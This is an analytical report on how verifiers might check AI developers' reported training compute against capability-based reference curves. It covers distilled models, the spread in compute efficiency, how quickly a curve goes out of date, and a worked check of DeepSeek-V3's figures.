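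A capability check can't determine s, because the student's score reflects everything the teacher learned. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models from its main estimate for this reason. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at inference can also raise a score without more pre-training, but they involve another model's training compute only if there is a teacher.

### Which upstream compute counts

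The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models include an annex on calculating training compute from either hardware or the model's architecture. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must count computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A developer that uses a teacher model to generate training text should therefore count the compute used to generate it. It is less clear that the wording covers the teacher's original training, which updated the teacher's parameters and not the student's.

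The European Commission also treats inherited compute separately when one company modifies another's model. According to its *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A student model trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs isn't a modification of the teacher in the usual sense, even if the student learns nearly everything from those outputs.

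Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train a teacher model, but they make an exception for open models and datasets that a developer gets free from someone else. They argue that the compute behind such resources is often impossible to trace and that everyone already has access to the resulting capabilities. They would let regulators count resources that the same developer had recently released, for example within the previous six months, so that a company couldn't publish a half-finished model and then leave its compute out of the final total.

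This exception is sensible for regulation, but it makes training compute a worse measure of capability, because two identical student models can have very different compute totals depending on who trained the teacher model.

Reference curves depend on what their underlying compute estimates include. Epoch AI's estimates, which Scher used for his catch-up rates, include pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data generation. The EU guidelines count synthetic data generation, so an honest report under them would be higher than Epoch AI's figure for the same model. The difference is small for a model like phi-4, but a verifier has to know about it before comparing the two figures.

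### The same model with two totals

Limite 1B illustrates the problem. Prignano and colleagues report 1.71 × 10^21 FLOP for the model, using the 6ND formula. They count pre-training, distillation and supervised fine-tuning, and state that they exclude reinforcement learning. The total also excludes the teacher model's compute.

Limite's main teacher was VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that Sina Weibo had released openly. It produced 5.5 million solutions to mathematics problems, about 26 billion tokens, and Limite learned from the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position. Before this stage, Limite solved 3.3% of the AIME 2026 problems, or 16.9% when the prompt told it to reason first. Afterwards it solved 81.7%, though some of the gain came from later tests allowing it to reason at much greater length. Even so, by the 6ND formula, one pass through those solutions took only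 about a tenth of the reported compute.

Running a 3-billion-parameter teacher for 26 billion tokens takes

2 × 3 × 10^9 × 26 × 10^9 ≈ 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP

which raises the total to 1.9 × 10^21. The teacher's own training was much more expensive. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, built it on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a programming model from Alibaba. According to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), that model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so its compute was

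6 × 3 × 10^9 × 5.5 × 10^12 ≈ 9.9 × 10^22 FLOP

Adding this gives 1.0 × 10^23, or 59 times the reported figure. Prignano and colleagues note that the teacher's training included more than the Coder stage. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) gives 18 trillion tokens for the general Qwen2.5 models. If the 3-billion-parameter version was first trained on all of these tokens, the total rises to 4.2 × 10^23.

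The models that Prignano and colleagues compare with Limite can serve as a rough reference curve. Those with similar AIME scores took 10 to 1,000 times as much training compute as Limite, or 1.7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

| What the total includes | Total FLOP | Compared with 1.7 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training, as reported | 1.7 × 10^21 | 100 times lower |
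| Also running the teacher | 1.9 × 10^21 | 92 times lower |
| Also the teacher's Coder training | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.7 times lower |
| Also 18 trillion tokens of earlier training | 4.2 × 10^23 | 2.5 times higher |

A verifier who compared the reported total with the curve would suspect that Paradigma had hidden 99% of its compute. If the total included the teacher's Coder training, the model would look ordinary. Both totals, 1.9 × 10^21 and 1.0 × 10^23, are defensible. Under the principles of Casper and colleagues, Paradigma can leave out VibeThinker's training because VibeThinker is another company's open model. If Alibaba had trained the base model, the teacher and the student in a single project, the same principles would require it to report at least the higher figure, even if the student had the same parameters and score.

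The good match in the third row is partly luck. The comparison models' totals cover different stages of training, and some leave out upstream compute. For VibeThinker-3B, Prignano and colleagues counted only the Coder stage. Adding all the missing training would also move the curve up. Limite's developers chose their data for tests like the AIME, so the curve is weak evidence of how much compute a general-purpose model of similar ability would need.

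Even the largest total in the table is incomplete. Xu and colleagues trained VibeThinker on solutions from stronger teachers that they don't name, and Limite's later fine-tuning used solutions from two of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models. Roughly a third of Limite's pre-training mixture, or 78 billion tokens, is synthetic documents and rewritten web pages, not counting any synthetic problems and solutions. If a model with 30 billion active parameters had written those tokens, generating them alone would have taken 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly three times the reported total. Generation's modest share of phi-4's compute budget is therefore a poor guide to its share when a small student learns from a large teacher.

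A verifier can't trace the chain of teachers all the way back, because it has no natural end, but can ask for each part of the compute separately. Casper and colleagues propose that developers file itemised reports with reasons for every exemption. If these reports list the compute for the student's training, data generation and any teacher's training separately, the verifier can count the same items for the model as for the reference curve. For a student with an outside teacher, comparing its score with the teacher's may be more useful than comparing it with any curve.

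Limite is far too small for the EU threshold to matter, but large developers distil too. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models by distilling them from the larger Behemoth. If a company used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student from it, the student's own training compute would be half the EU threshold, but the total for both models would be 3.5 times the threshold.

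## How wide the error is and how quickly a reference curve goes out of date

Two honest developers can use the same amount of training compute in the same month, count it the same way, and still get very different scores. This spread in compute efficiency, or dispersion, limits the accuracy of a reference curve from the day a verifier fits it. A second error, from the curve's age, grows every month.

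### How much models released at the same time differ

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured this spread for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading companies owe their success to private techniques or simply to more compute. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, adjusted it for random guessing, converted it to log-odds and fitted a regression:

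C = β₀ + k log F + δ + ν + ε

The first two terms are an ordinary reference curve. The other three split a model's distance from that curve. All models released in the same period share δ, all models from the same developer share ν, and ε is what remains for the individual model.

The estimated slope k was 0.79, the figure used in earlier examples. Its standard error was 0.19, so slopes from about 0.4 to 1.2 are plausible.

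Models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023) at equal compute and for the same developer. Dividing by the slope gives 0.88, so the later models were about 7.5 (10^0.88) times as efficient.

| Comparison | Difference in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Last period against first period | 7.5× |
| Most efficient developers against the group of small developers | 61× |
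| 90th against 10th percentile of models, after removing period and developer effects | 41× |
| The same, on the hardest problems in MATH | 186× |

The midpoints of the first and last periods are almost 20 months apart, so the shared gain of 7.5 corresponds to a halving time of about seven months. That is close to the eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated from older models and different tests.

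The 61-fold difference between developers needs careful interpretation. Microsoft and Nvidia had the highest estimates, and the comparison group consists of small developers, many of which are not companies with large research budgets. Among the ten companies named in the regression, the widest gap is 27-fold, between Nvidia and DeepSeek. Some of the advantage probably comes from compute used by other models. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible private techniques, and Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on synthetic data.

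The developer estimates also change a lot with the sample. In the full regression, xAI is an estimated 2.8 times as efficient as Meta. When the researchers used only the larger half of the major developers' models, the slope fell to 0.47 and the gap between the two companies rose to 52-fold. A verifier trying to correct for a developer's efficiency would have little basis for choosing between these estimates.

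The 41-fold figure matters most for checking a single report. It measures the difference between models after removing the average efficiency of their developer and release period, so knowing who trained a model and when still leaves a very wide range of plausible compute. The researchers suggest the differences come from experimentation, fine-tuning choices and specialisation. Bad luck in training is probably a minor cause, because Ruan and colleagues found that compute predicted capability closely within a family of models built to one recipe. Most of the spread is between recipes, which evidently differ quite a lot even among one company's models.

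### Compute matters more at the frontier, but by how much?

Mertens and colleagues also found that compute accounts for 80–90% of the performance of the highest-scoring models. This percentage is the share of a top score that their fitted equation attributes to compute, so it doesn't mean that a verifier can infer a frontier model's compute to within 10 or 20%. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and 45% among major developers.

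The researchers compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last. GPT-4.5's individual effect was 1.3 lower in log-odds, which at the 0.79 slope means it was about 44 times less compute-efficient. GPT-4.5 still scored higher because, on their figures, OpenAI used nearly 5,000 times as much compute.

That compute figure is an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and the researchers acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. When they repeated the analysis without these estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model in the last period, and compute still contributed most of the improvement. But they gave DeepSeek-V3 a training compute of 10^25.8 FLOP, which is 6ND for all 671 billion of its parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only 37 billion parameters are active for each token, and using that number gives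 10^24.5 FLOP, about 18 times lower.

With the correction, compute would have grown only fourfold between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3, instead of the paper's 70-fold. At the 0.79 slope, fourfold growth explains about a quarter of the rise in log-odds, while 70-fold growth explains about four-fifths. The same mistake would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, which may be why it ranks last among the ten companies. Most models in the dataset aren't mixtures of experts, so the overall slope may not change much, but the 80–90% figure is weaker than the robustness check suggests.

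Below the frontier, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell quickly. In January 2023, the major-developer model that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro with the least training compute was Google's Flan-UL2, at 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress and company techniques contributed about equally. Including small developers raises the reduction to 8,000-fold, but that figure probably reflects one unusual model, or one bad compute estimate, more than what a typical developer can do.

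### What happens if nobody updates the curve

A verifier who keeps using an old curve overestimates a typical model's compute by a factor equal to the efficiency gained since the curve was made. That factor is 2^(t/T), where t is the curve's age and T is the halving time, both in months. If T is eight months and a developer honestly reports 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a year-old curve would give an estimate of 1.7 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. As long as recipes improve, this error always makes honest reports look too low.

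The period of validity is the time until this factor reaches the largest error that the verifier will tolerate:

period of validity = T × log₂(tolerance)

| Halving time | Error after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Months until a 2-fold error | Months until a 10-fold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3× | 28× | 147× | 5 | 17 |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 8× | 23× | 8 | 27 |
| 14 months | 1.8× | 3.3× | 5.9× | 14 | 47 |

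A reference curve stays valid for one halving time if it is used to detect the factor of two that Shavit's verification scheme is designed to catch. Under the more extreme published rates, that period would range from about 18 months, at the 1.6-fold yearly rate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, to two months, at the rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

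In practice, a curve would go out of date sooner than this, because the calculation assumes that ageing is the only source of error. If inaccurate scoring has already added a factor of 1.26, ageing can add only a factor of 1.59 before the total error reaches a factor of two. With an eight-month halving time, that takes a little over five months.

A reference curve is also partly out of date by the time the verifier fits it. If the reference models came out steadily over the previous year, their average age is already six months. With an eight-month halving time, the curve would be off by a factor of two just two months after publication, even with perfect scoring.

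### What remains after correcting for age

Dividing the curve's estimate by 2^(t/T) removes the bias on average if the verifier has the right rate, but it doesn't reduce the dispersion. It also adds error, because nobody knows the rate precisely.

These errors multiply the compute estimate, so it's easier to work with their base-10 logarithms, which add. On this scale, an error of 0.3 is a factor of two and an error of 1 is a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) also add.

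In a normal distribution, the 90th and 10th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. The logarithm of 41 is 1.61, so the standard deviation from dispersion is

1.61 / 2.56 ≈ 0.63

The uncertainty about the rate can also be converted to a standard deviation. The yearly correction on the logarithmic scale is 0.26 with a halving time of 14 months and 0.72 with a halving time of five months. If those two values bound a 95% interval, they are 3.92 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is about 0.12 for each year of the curve's age. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a wider range, a yearly fall by a factor of 1 to 50, for which the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 1.70 / 3.92, or about 0.43.

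A verifier who uses too low a rate makes the same mistake for every year of correction. The error therefore grows in proportion to the curve's age, and the total standard deviation after t years is

S = √(0.63² + (s × t)²)

where s is 0.12 or 0.43. The verifier can now choose how large a gap to require before rejecting a report. If 95% of honest developers should pass, the corrected estimate must exceed the reported figure by at least

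10^(1.645 × S)

because only 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean.

| Age of the curve | Smallest detectable gap, halving time of 5 to 14 months | Smallest detectable gap, yearly fall of 1 to 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| New | 11× | 11× |
| 1 year | 11× | 18× |
| 2 years | 13× | 58× |
| 3 years | 15× | 240× |

Even with a new curve, a verifier can't justify accusing a developer of underreporting unless the compute estimate is about 11 times the reported figure. If a developer reports slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, the estimate would have to reach about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. With a three-year-old curve, it would have to reach 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP under the narrower range of rates of efficiency gain, or 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP under the wider one.

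The wider range is the better choice for a curve more than a year old, because the 5-to-14-month interval assumes that one statistical model is right and describes text prediction only up to 2023. The wider range isn't especially pessimistic either. Its standard deviation is 0.43 a year, compared with 0.55 for Anson Ho's 2026 guess for Epoch AI, which gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year for efficiency gains.

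The choice of rate hardly matters for a new curve. Uncertainty about the rate would take more than five years to match the effect of dispersion with the narrower range, and about a year and a half with the wider one. A verifier who refits the curve every few months would therefore gain much more from understanding why models of the same date differ than from a better estimate of the halving time.

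### How many developers the check would catch

The verifier raises an objection when the gap reaches 11-fold, but the check doesn't reliably catch an 11-fold understatement. A developer that understates its compute by exactly this factor has an even chance of passing, because its recipe is as likely to be worse than average as better. An understatement would have to be about 37-fold for the check to catch it 80% of the time, and nearly 120-fold to catch it 95% of the time.

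The check misses most smaller understatements. With a new curve and this cutoff, the verifier would question 12% of developers that hid half their compute, compared with 5% of honest ones. If most developers are honest, most of those questioned would be honest too.

Using an old curve without adjusting for its age makes false accusations much more common. Suppose the verifier keeps the 11-fold cutoff but doesn't correct the estimate, and compute requirements halve every eight months. The share of honest developers that fail the check rises from 5% to 18% after one year, 42% after two and 69% after three. Correcting the estimate with a roughly right rate is well worth doing, even though the corrected estimate remains poor.

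Detecting a twofold gap at the same 5% error rate would require a total standard deviation of 0.18. Even with no uncertainty from any other source, the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile would have to fall from 41 to about 3. A single benchmark score from a general pool of models is far too imprecise for this.

### Where these figures could be wrong

Some of the dispersion behind the 41-fold gap is measurement noise. Mertens and colleagues had to estimate compute for many models, and they used pre-training tokens alone when they couldn't find a fine-tuning token count. Some scores came from developers, and a single benchmark can't measure general capability perfectly. If errors in the reference models' compute figures caused half the variance, removing them would lower the standard deviation to about 0.45 and the detectable gap for a new curve to 5.4-fold. Errors in the scores are harder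 to remove, because the score of the model under examination has them too.

The 41-fold gap also excludes differences between developers, which makes the check look better than it is. It applies when the verifier already knows how efficient the developer usually is. The ten named companies' effects have a standard deviation of about 0.46 on the logarithmic scale. Adding this for a company with no track record raises the total standard deviation to 0.78 and the detectable gap to 19-fold. These figures are rough, because part of the spread among the ten estimates is statistical error.

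Uncertainty in the slope matters when the model under examination is much larger than the reference models. The slope's standard error is about 24% of its value. If the curve is reliable for models trained with 10^23 FLOP and the verifier extends it to 10^25, the slope adds an error of about 0.49 orders of magnitude. Combined with dispersion, this means the verifier can detect only gaps of about 20-fold or more. That threshold would be higher if a recipe's advantage grows with scale.

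The choice of benchmark can shift every estimate in the same direction. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability scores averaged 0.12 units higher when they were based on benchmarks that leading developers publicly report than when they were based on benchmarks those developers don't report. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it would double the implied compute if converted with the slope from model families.

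For mathematics, the 186-fold gap gives a standard deviation of 0.89, which raises the detectable gap to 29-fold for a new curve. A high mathematics score is also even weaker evidence of total compute than a high general-knowledge score, because developers have deliberately trained models on mathematics to different degrees.

A normal distribution is also only a convenient assumption. If very efficient models are more common than it predicts, more than 5% of honest developers will fail an 11-fold cutoff. Independence is doubtful too. Whitfill objected to the older efficiency estimates because a developer's algorithmic advantage may affect how much compute it uses, and dispersion would then distort the estimated rate. The table is therefore only a rough guide to size, and the difference between 11 and 13 in it is not meaningful.

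### Is AI-assisted research changing the rate?

All these calculations assume that efficiency improves at a constant rate. Developers now use AI systems for much of their programming, and if this speeds up research, a correction based on past progress will be too small.

There is good evidence that capabilities have risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of trend to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's general capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The best description was one straight line for models that don't reason at length and another for models that do, with the reasoning models starting with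 a jump and then improving two to three times as fast.

This isn't the same as a doubling or tripling of training efficiency. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning at about the same time. Inference compute doesn't count as training compute, and many published compute figures leave out some or all of the reinforcement learning. The three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. It allowed each model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration.

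For models that don't reason at length, the regression by Mertens and colleagues shows no faster rate. The shared gain was 0.702 in log-odds by the second period and 0.692 by the third, so the whole 7.5-fold gain came before mid-2024 and the estimate for the following months is about zero. This isn't strong evidence of a slowdown, because if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the data still allow a gain of up to about 3.5-fold between those periods, more than an eight-month halving time would produce. Developers had also begun to put their best new methods into reasoning models, which the regression excluded.

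More direct evidence of AI's effect on research comes mostly from the companies doing that research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can measure a model's research skills but not how much the model speeds up AI development. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published results from the original code and data, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. A model that can do this is probably useful to researchers, but reproducing a result doesn't improve a training recipe.

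Records of programming work are closer to what a verifier wants. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that so much of Anthropic's code now comes from its own models that human review has become the bottleneck. But code is only one input to research, and a fourfold increase in large code changes could produce a much smaller increase in the next model's efficiency, because developers must still test new methods in training runs, which take compute however quickly they write the code.

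Coordination may limit the effect even if AI systems take over the research entirely. In a July 2026 report published by Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that progress would depend on how well developers can divide work among millions of automated researchers and combine the results.

Economic models give mixed answers on whether AI progress will speed itself up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes from a rough calculation that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Tadepalli estimates how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above one and slows down if it is below. His estimate is 1.07, but the 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 includes both outcomes.

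He then requires a similar condition for capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and his estimate of 3.45 meets it by a much wider margin. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations. That share depended heavily on the starting rate of efficiency progress, rising from zero in the slowest fifth of simulations to 85% in the fastest. His model concerns the compute used to run automated researchers and holds the total amount fixed, so these percentages aren't forecasts for training compute. They do show that the uncertain rate of efficiency progress that determines today's correction also affects how quickly that correction might become obsolete.

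A steady trend would offer only limited reassurance. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the balance between feedback from AI and the growing difficulty of further research. In this model, progress can become self-amplifying before it visibly accelerates, and it can also be very fast without being self-amplifying. If organisations share their improvements, progress across the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single developer's progress does. A verifier who looked for acceleration at one company could therefore miss the start of acceleration across the field.

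A verifier has no good reason, on current evidence, to adopt a particular faster rate of improvement in training efficiency. But the evidence is also a poor basis for assuming the old rate will hold for another three years, which is another reason to use the wider range in the error table.

### How soon a verifier would notice

If the rate of efficiency gains doubles and the verifier misses the change, the resulting error grows gradually. Suppose the true halving time falls from eight months to four while the verifier continues to correct for eight. The estimate is then too high by a further factor of 1.3 after three months and 2.8 after a year. Early detection would keep this error small compared with dispersion.

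*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether benchmark scores could reveal such a change. The researchers simulated models whose capability rose by 0.55 units a year until a chosen date and faster after that, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. Each model received noisy scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers estimated capability from those scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the best models, and counted an acceleration as detected when the line was sufficiently steeper after the bend than before it.

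The method detected a doubling within two or three months when noise was moderate and every model followed the faster trend. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, larger accelerations were hardly any quicker to detect.

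The method also raised false alarms when the researchers tested it on data generated with no acceleration. It did so 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the rate had doubled, and the method always detected a doubling, a 38% false-positive rate would mean that fewer than a quarter of its alarms were correct. The researchers recommend it only as a way to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

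Applied to real models, the method detected a change in the rate of progress in April 2024. The best models had gained 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 a year afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 was just short of the factor of two that the researchers required, so the apparent near-doubling didn't officially count.

The method has a more basic problem when used for a compute check. It tests for faster growth in capability, but the verifier needs to know about faster growth in efficiency. With the paper's slope from model families, fivefold yearly growth in training compute adds about 0.27 units to capability each year. Efficiency gains of 6-fold a year add about 0.30, for a total of 0.57. If efficiency progress doubled in speed, to 36-fold a year, the total would rise to 0.87. Capability would then grow only 1.5 times as fast as before, so a test that requires its growth rate to double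 would not detect the change.

After a year, a verifier who missed the change and still corrected by a factor of 6 would overestimate every honest developer's compute 6-fold. Lowering the required ratio from 2 to 1.5 would make such a change easier to catch but would also cause more false alarms.

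## A worked check: DeepSeek-V3's reported training compute

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open model that performed about as well as GPT-4o on many benchmarks, and reported that training it took 2.788 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. A verifier can use these three figures to check the reported compute in several ways.

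Many people doubted the reported figure, especially after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. According to Epoch AI, one reason was that V3 seemed too capable for its compute. People who doubted the figure for this reason were in effect running a capability check. Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much compute and did much worse on benchmarks.

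### What the reported hours cover

Pre-training took 2.664 million of the GPU hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total cost is $5.576 million. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that this figure excludes earlier research and test runs, but public discussion often compared it with American companies' total spending on AI.

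In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) said that $6 million was the wrong figure for the cost of the model. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper-generation chips, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. They estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. They are right that developing V3 cost far more than $6 million, but DeepSeek gave that figure only for the final training run.

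The size of the fleet has little bearing on whether that claim is true. DeepSeek says it used 2,048 H800s, which would take 54 days to supply the reported pre-training GPU-hours. With 10,000 H800s, it could have done four times as much computation in about 44 days. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek could have done a much larger run and hidden it, but so could any company that owns more chips than it uses for one model.

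The reported hours also leave out the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Epoch AI estimated that the main phase used 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. It had to take the batch size from an earlier DeepSeek paper, and thought the true compute could easily be half its estimate. A later phase may have used as much compute as the main one. A verifier who compared R1's scores with V3's compute would therefore be using an incomplete total, and would also be crediting training with gains that came from R1's long reasoning.

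### Checking the operations against the chip-hours

The standard formula gives V3's pre-training compute as

F ≈ 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is about a third of the EU threshold. Anyone can check the parameter count, because DeepSeek published the model's weights. Epoch AI used the published configuration to confirm that the experts that share out the tokens hold 653 of the model's 671 billion parameters. The number of tokens is harder to check, as Amodei notes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, his January 2025 essay. If DeepSeek understated the compute of this run, it probably did so by understating the tokens.

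Dividing the operations by the pre-training time gives the average speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10^24 / (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second

or about 340 trillion. Using all 2.788 million hours lowers it to about 330 trillion.

To judge whether that speed is plausible, a verifier needs the chip's peak speed at the precision used. DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit number format that in theory runs twice as fast as the usual 16-bit one. The utilisation figures in DeepSeek's later hardware paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), imply a 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion operations per second. The FP8 peak is therefore about 1,980 trillion, and V3's training ran at 17% of it. Epoch AI had calculated 23% because it assumed a slower version of the H800 than the later paper describes.

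Even 23% is low compared with the roughly 50% common in training, probably because V3's experts sit on different chips, which must constantly exchange data. Epoch AI estimated that sending each token's data to its experts could have taken 11 days if all of it went over the slower network between servers. Sending the results back and repeating the exchange for the parameter adjustments could have pushed the total past 55 days, longer than the whole run. DeepSeek avoided most of this delay by computing while the data moved and by keeping more of the traffic inside each server. Epoch AI concluded that the reported hours were, if anything, high for this architecture.

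*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the original figure. The paper also gives a higher speed per chip, 385 trillion operations per second on its lower count, because it includes the work of comparing tokens with one another, which 6ND leaves out. Counted that way, the run took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 12% more than the 6ND estimate.

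The agreement makes some kinds of false report unlikely. If DeepSeek had trained on four times as many tokens in the reported hours, each chip would have averaged about 1,370 trillion operations per second, or 69% of its peak, which is hard to believe given the communication problem. But if DeepSeek had understated tokens and hours by the same factor, the calculated speed would still look normal. Outsiders have only DeepSeek's word for every figure except the parameter count, including the figures in the later paper.

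### The capability check against Llama 3.1

The obvious model to compare with V3 is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier. Meta used about 11 times as many GPU-hours, on H100s, which Patel and colleagues say have the same computing power as the H800s used for V3. Llama's training also took about 11 times as many operations, because it had 11 times as many active parameters and a similar number of training tokens.

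Suppose first that the two models are equally capable. A curve through Llama then implies that V3 needed about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. With a halving time of eight months, five months of progress explains a factor of

2^(5/8) ≈ 1.5

and dividing 11 by 1.5 leaves about 7. V3's reported compute is therefore a seventh of what the corrected curve predicts.

The sevenfold gap is too small to justify an objection. The cutoff would be 11-fold even if V3 were compared with a new curve fitted to many models. This comparison is less certain because it uses a single reference model, which may itself be unusually inefficient and comes from a different developer. Allowing for both models' dispersion and for differences between developers raises the standard deviation to about 1.1 on the base-10 logarithmic scale and the cutoff to about 65-fold. Roughly one in five comparisons between honest developers would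 show a gap of at least sevenfold in this direction. V3 is also a mixture of experts and Llama isn't, which could explain up to a factor of two.

Assuming equal capability makes the gap look more certain than it is. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the two base models under the same test conditions, and the table shows some of those scores converted to compute using the earlier slope of 0.79. That slope comes from MMLU-Pro, so the estimates in the other rows are rougher.

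| Benchmark | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | V3's implied compute relative to Llama's | Gap after correcting for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-High, reading comprehension | 51.3% | 56.8% | 0.5× | 4× |
| HellaSwag | 88.9% | 89.2% | 0.9× | 7× |
| MMLU | 87.1% | 84.4% | 1.9× | 14× |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | 52.8% | 4.1× | 29× |
| MATH | 61.6% | 49.0% | 4.5× | 32× |

Llama did slightly better on a direct test of text prediction, with 0.542 bits per byte against V3's 0.548 (lower is better), which supports the sevenfold figure. The MMLU-Pro and MATH results cast more doubt on DeepSeek's reported compute, but even those gaps are below the cutoff of 65. DeepSeek ran all of these tests itself.

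Changing the reference model matters as much as changing the benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came out about three months before V3 and, by the 6ND formula, took about 2.4 times as much compute as V3. Its base model scored 58.3% on MMLU-Pro, so the age-corrected gap is only about fourfold, compared with 29-fold against Llama. Much of the larger gap seems to come from Llama, which many people already thought had used a lot of compute for its performance.

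The sevenfold gap can be read as weak evidence of under-reporting. If DeepSeek had used seven times the reported compute, V3 would be as efficient as Llama after correcting for age. With a standard deviation of 1.1 orders of magnitude, the observed gap is about 1.3 times as probable under that assumption as under an honest report. The 29-fold gap on MMLU-Pro is also weak evidence, since it is about 2.4 times as probable if DeepSeek hid enough compute to account for all of it. But the check can't rule out under-reporting either. V3's scores are compatible with an understatement of slightly more than threefold, which would have been enough to hide a run above the EU threshold.

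Epoch AI attributed V3's advantage over Llama 3 70B to several architectural improvements that Llama lacks, and possibly to better training data. One of the improvements, a more compact way of storing information about earlier text, did well in DeepSeek's own experiments, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust them. Patel and colleagues suspected that some of the training data came from OpenAI's models, which would also raise V3's scores without adding to its own training compute.

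Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting, and the reported figure is probably accurate. The public weights and the plausible chip speed are the best evidence for it. The benchmark comparison provides almost no evidence for or against it.

### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek. His essay argued for stronger American controls on chip exports to China, and he wanted to show that DeepSeek's efficiency was no reason to relax them. He accepted the $6 million figure and argued that V3 would have been "on trend" even if it had cost about an eighth as much to train as comparable American models.

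He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay, so by then an equally good model should have cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, which brings the expected saving to about eightfold. He said that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million to $50 million, V3 cost between five and nine times less than Sonnet.

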